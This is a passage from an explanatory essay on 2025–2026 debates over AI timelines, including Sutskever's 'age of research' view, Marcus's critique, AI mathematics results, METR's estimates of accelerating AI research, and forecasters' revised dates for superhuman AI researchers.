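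Sutton still held this view in 2026. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that in a lecture there in May he described large-scale pre-training as a "dead end" for superintelligence. On a Sequoia Capital podcast, he put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, also called synthetic data (training data that AI or a simulator produces) "a big mistake". They think an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it acts, because the world is much more complex than any agent or simulator.

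Sutton is a strange ally for Marcus. His best-known essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argues that general methods exploiting more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in, whereas Marcus wants to build in more of that knowledge. The researchers on Marcus's list agree that scaling language models is not enough, but not on what should replace it.

### Had language models run their course?

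In his post, Marcus went further than Sutskever had. He asked readers to suppose that he and Sutskever were right, that AGI would never emerge directly from language models, and that the models had, to a certain extent, "run their course".

The past year's progress in mathematics is strong evidence against this. When Tier 4, the top level of the FrontierMath set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

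Sutskever used his story of the two students to warn people not to trust high test scores. But that warning does not apply to problems nobody had solved, because companies had no answers to train on. Fortune (2026) traced a series of results from mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Scientific American reported on a later result about the equations of fluid motion. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but he also raised questions about the proof's origins.

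The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how quickly this moved. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a new result about the related zeta function while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

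These results also answer Bouchard, who asked in November 2025 why no language model had produced one correct and novel idea in any field after trillions of words of output. They are much weaker evidence against the complaint about learning, because mathematics suits RL unusually well (a computer can check a proof) and models still need far more data than people. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that babies still learn language much faster and more efficiently than models do.

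In May, Marcus called the Erdős result "Clearly impressive" in a post subtitled "Always read the fine print" (Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). A stronger reply is his observation, reported in You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus*, that some celebrated recent systems, which add reasoning steps and tools to neural networks, "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

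This argument has considerable merit. Lean is a symbolic system, and in a 2022 essay Marcus named formal verification as one of the advantages of symbols. His broad definition of a hybrid also predates these results. In the same essay, he counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a hybrid because it combined deep learning with a symbolic search through possible moves. RL is also a different method from pre-training, so it would be wrong to credit these results to larger pre-training runs alone.

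But the reply weakens part of his original case. Companies were already training models with RL and giving them tools when he wrote his post. If those systems count as neurosymbolic, the companies were not just doing "the same experiment over and over", as he had claimed, and some of the trillion dollars went to the kind of AI he recommends. If they don't count, language models still had plenty of room to improve. Marcus can still say that the companies adopted hybrids late and by accident, but that is a much milder charge than wasting a trillion dollars.

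By November 2026, Marcus was arguing mostly about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) wrote that prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits "remain elusive", as he had warned since 2023. He allowed that models might be getting more reliable, but thought this might not happen fast enough to justify the trillions investors were putting in. On 16 November, in *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped. He pointed out that Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61% since he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble".

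Three days later Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. A year earlier, an article in The Atlantic that Marcus quoted had put its value at $183 billion. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion.

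Neither figure shows whether the investment will be profitable. Most of Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' spending on AI, and investors can be wrong about what Anthropic is worth. Companies are also borrowing more of the money now. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

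Marcus may therefore turn out to be right about the finances. He predicted that rivals would quickly copy each advance and push prices down, and if that happens, companies can lose money even on a remarkable technology. That would not make him right that language models had run their course. Even on Sutskever's view, much of the trillion dollars would not have been wasted, because his age of research still needs big computers.

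## What forecasters concluded, and what a year of progress changed

The table sets Sutskever's "5 to 20" years beside what Patel and Kokotajlo expected in 2025.

| Who, and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result | Late 2030 to late 2045 |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 (even odds) |
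| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning at a human level | Roughly late 2030 to late 2035 |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | AI that learns on the job, as Patel described it | End of 2028 (even odds) |

Patel's dates fall inside Sutskever's range, and Kokotajlo's falls about two years before it. These three forecasts are for similar enough events to compare, but many others in the debate are for different events, such as the automation of AI research or the start of an intelligence explosion. A year later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was still reminding readers that "different people are talking about different things". Even the best-known date was easy to misread. Three days before the interview, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

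### Mowshowitz on the interview

Mowshowitz went through the interview nearly point by point in December 2025. He agreed with Sutskever that models are less useful than their test scores suggest, and wrote that this is true even when their developer does little to target the tests. Sutskever had said that the gifted student has "it", and Mowshowitz thought models had "anti-it" and made up for this with volume. He also saw merit in Sutskever's claim that SSI could compete on a smaller budget.

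But Mowshowitz thought Sutskever, who found human robustness staggering, overrated people. He wrote that people don't generalize all that well and that models learn some things better than critics notice.

His main disagreement was with the prediction that current work will "peter out". He doubted that companies had ever stopped doing research in the background. He complained that people who say the field needs another breakthrough tend to talk as if there will never be one. He thought any forecast that assumes companies carry on as they are should include their usual rate of discovery, in which a few of many long shots succeed. He accepted that progress might still stall short of Sutskever's learner, but thought a long stall unlikely ("a large underdog to stay that way for long").

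Part of this dispute is about words. Mowshowitz counts ideas nobody has had yet as part of the "current approach" and Sutskever doesn't, so the two could expect the same events and describe them differently. But they also disagree about how routine the missing idea is. Mowshowitz treats it as one more discovery of the kind the field keeps making, while Sutskever thinks it is fundamental.

Mowshowitz was harsher about safety, calling Sutskever's thinking on alignment, the problem of making AI want what its makers intend, "relatively shallow". Sutskever wanted to show the public increasingly powerful systems and hoped that someone could somehow cap the power of the strongest ones. Mowshowitz considered this muddling through, but gave him credit for admitting he had no good answer.

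Mowshowitz distinguished three positions on timelines: superintelligence is likely within ten years, it is unlikely within ten years but quite plausible within twenty, or AI will remain an ordinary technology indefinitely. He found only the third unreasonable, and he accused people in the industry and in politics of defending the second when challenged and then acting on the third. Sutskever's range covers both positions Mowshowitz found reasonable, so it doesn't support ignoring the possibility of superintelligence. Like Greenblatt, Mowshowitz thought that a machine that learns as efficiently as a person would already be a superintelligence.

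### Does a missing idea mean a long wait?

Bouchard had argued that nobody can schedule a breakthrough. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more technical reason for doubt. Language models begin as imitation learners, trained to reproduce what people write, and Byrnes argues that more text or more practice tasks alone cannot turn an imitation learner into a true continual learner. He left open whether someone could change the later stages of training enough to fix this, but said he believed it "isn't possible". If he is right, companies can't build a continual learner through small changes to their current products, and the smooth trends of the past few years are of little use in predicting when they will build one.

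Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, argued the other side in 2026. Companies are content to scale while scaling works, but if it stopped working, they would all start looking for a new method at once. The field had far fewer people and far less money in the 2010s, when it found the transformer. More searchers don't guarantee a discovery, but they are a reason to doubt that the next idea will take as long as the last one did.

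A reader of Alexander's post suggested a commercial reason why nobody sells a continual learner yet. Companies replace their best models every few months, so a customer's copy that had been learning the business would have to start again from the new version. If so, the absence of such a product is weak evidence that it is hard to build. Another reader argued in Sutskever's favor that an AI that learned on the job 100 times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in five or ten, and that hardly any employer would accept this.

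AI researchers also take the pessimistic case seriously without expecting it. In September 2026 Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, described much the same failure as Sutskever had, in which models excel at whatever someone turns into a test or practice environment but never quite generalize beyond it and can't learn continually. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent. Charlie O'Neill, of Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip, which nobody knows.

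The interview seems to have changed few people's forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The reasons the three forecasters listed were all measurements or impressions of new models. For example, they had concluded that the length of task models could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously thought.

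### The measurements that did move forecasts

Those figures come from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

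Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had found the same rate and predicted that it would fall in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. No slowdown is visible yet. Sutskever believed that RL had already overtaken pre-training in compute by the time of the interview, and if he was right, the slowdown should already have begun. But the 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, and he had said models look best on tasks of that kind. Finishing a long task also doesn't show that a model can get better at a job over six months.

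METR's other November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had more effect. A small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they looked at test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, measured from March 2024 to October 2025 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

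The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

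Forecasters still took it very seriously. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quoted Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, calling it the most important update on the subject in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (That is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, AI's share of a doubling if the different causes multiply.) They estimated that this put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

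In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. After METR's report, all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

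They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' "research taste", or judgment about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the rise in the speedup employees report from AI gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. The methods mostly agree, but several depend on METR's estimate or on companies' reports about themselves, so they don't independently confirm one another. Lifland and colleagues also could not determine why their model had been so wrong three months after its last revision.

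Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that people were reacting too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually dispute the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because other fields may lack the data to learn from. He thought nothing METR found should change their minds about that step. He also suspected that Anthropic had been running more experiments because it had more chips for them. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too.

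Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought they should have revised their expectations months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the same acceleration. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went further than most. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

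### Patel changes his mind

Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* on 13 November, eight days after METR's report, that he now expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come the next year. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was most of a decade away. He cited METR's report and OpenAI's figures on its own staff. Among the top tenth of AI users at OpenAI's research division, daily use of internal coding agents rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer.

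Patel's main argument draws on mathematics, where models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved some of the hardest problems anyway, and argued that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want theorems mainly for the understanding they bring, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Persistently working through a long list of possible improvements would therefore be very valuable to the company, even if it produced no deep theory.

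Patel's example was the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years sooner, because researchers had already seen that attention, one of its main components, could process long sequences efficiently. That would have meant connecting existing ideas from neighboring areas, as models had been doing in mathematics.

This is close to Kokotajlo's 2025 argument that automated research would solve continual learning. Patel had doubted that argument because models lacked a child's ability to learn. The mathematics results directly counter his doubt, since models without that ability found proofs that experts had sought for decades. So Patel, who used to think AI needed continual learning before it could transform the world, now expects automated researchers to supply it.

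Patel hasn't withdrawn his complaint about existing models. In his reply to critics, he said these models were worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but couldn't be his video editor. He expects general ability to come later, when AI researchers make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

Cindy Wu, one of those critics, objected that someone has to define a score worth improving before anyone can improve it, and that defining one is most of the work of building AGI. Patel proposed several such scores, including a model's error on text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game test is a fair measure of what Sutskever said was missing. Patel also argued that improvements in learning methods spread well beyond the tasks that prompted them, as the transformer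 did after its inventors built it for translation. He cited a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better network designs did. Han also found that the gains from data came mostly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

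Wu's objection is still strong. Companies that want a good score for mastering new games can train on thousands of games, which would bring back the problem of the two students. The story about the transformer also relies on hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had plenty of other promising ideas that failed. As Patel had reminded Sutskever, researchers also needed large-scale tests to establish the transformer. Automated researchers would need chips to run similar tests.

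### Erdil, Lambert and slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees because of this kind of limit. Speaking with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said their main difference was over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI keeps finding ways to get more out of them, and each improvement speeds up the next, so ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel summarized the disagreement as a probability of about 20% versus more than 50% that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

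Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expected models' inefficiency with data to "melt away relatively quickly" after that, so the intelligence explosion would soon produce the data efficiency that Sutskever considers missing. Erdil's median for the full automation of work was 2040, well inside Sutskever's range. But he expected AI in 2027 that could beat any game on Steam, the game store. If he is right about both, AI could pass Patel's video-game test more than a decade before it can do everyone's job.

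Nathan Lambert (2026) was one of the few to later mention the interview by name, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He thought Sutskever had been "early" in declaring an era of research. He argued that coding agents have since made it much easier to try out ideas, so having good ideas is starting to matter more than being able to implement them. He expected models to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI within a few years but didn't think this would make them very different in kind.

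Sutskever does not appear to have given a new range since the interview, and by July 2026 SSI had published too little for outsiders to revise his forecast. A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary noticed that 5 to 20 years is about what SSI's investors need to believe, since a young company would have no time to catch up with the leaders on a shorter timeline. The forecasts of November 2026 imply a much shorter timeline, in which the biggest companies would have automated researchers that could look for the same idea as SSI.
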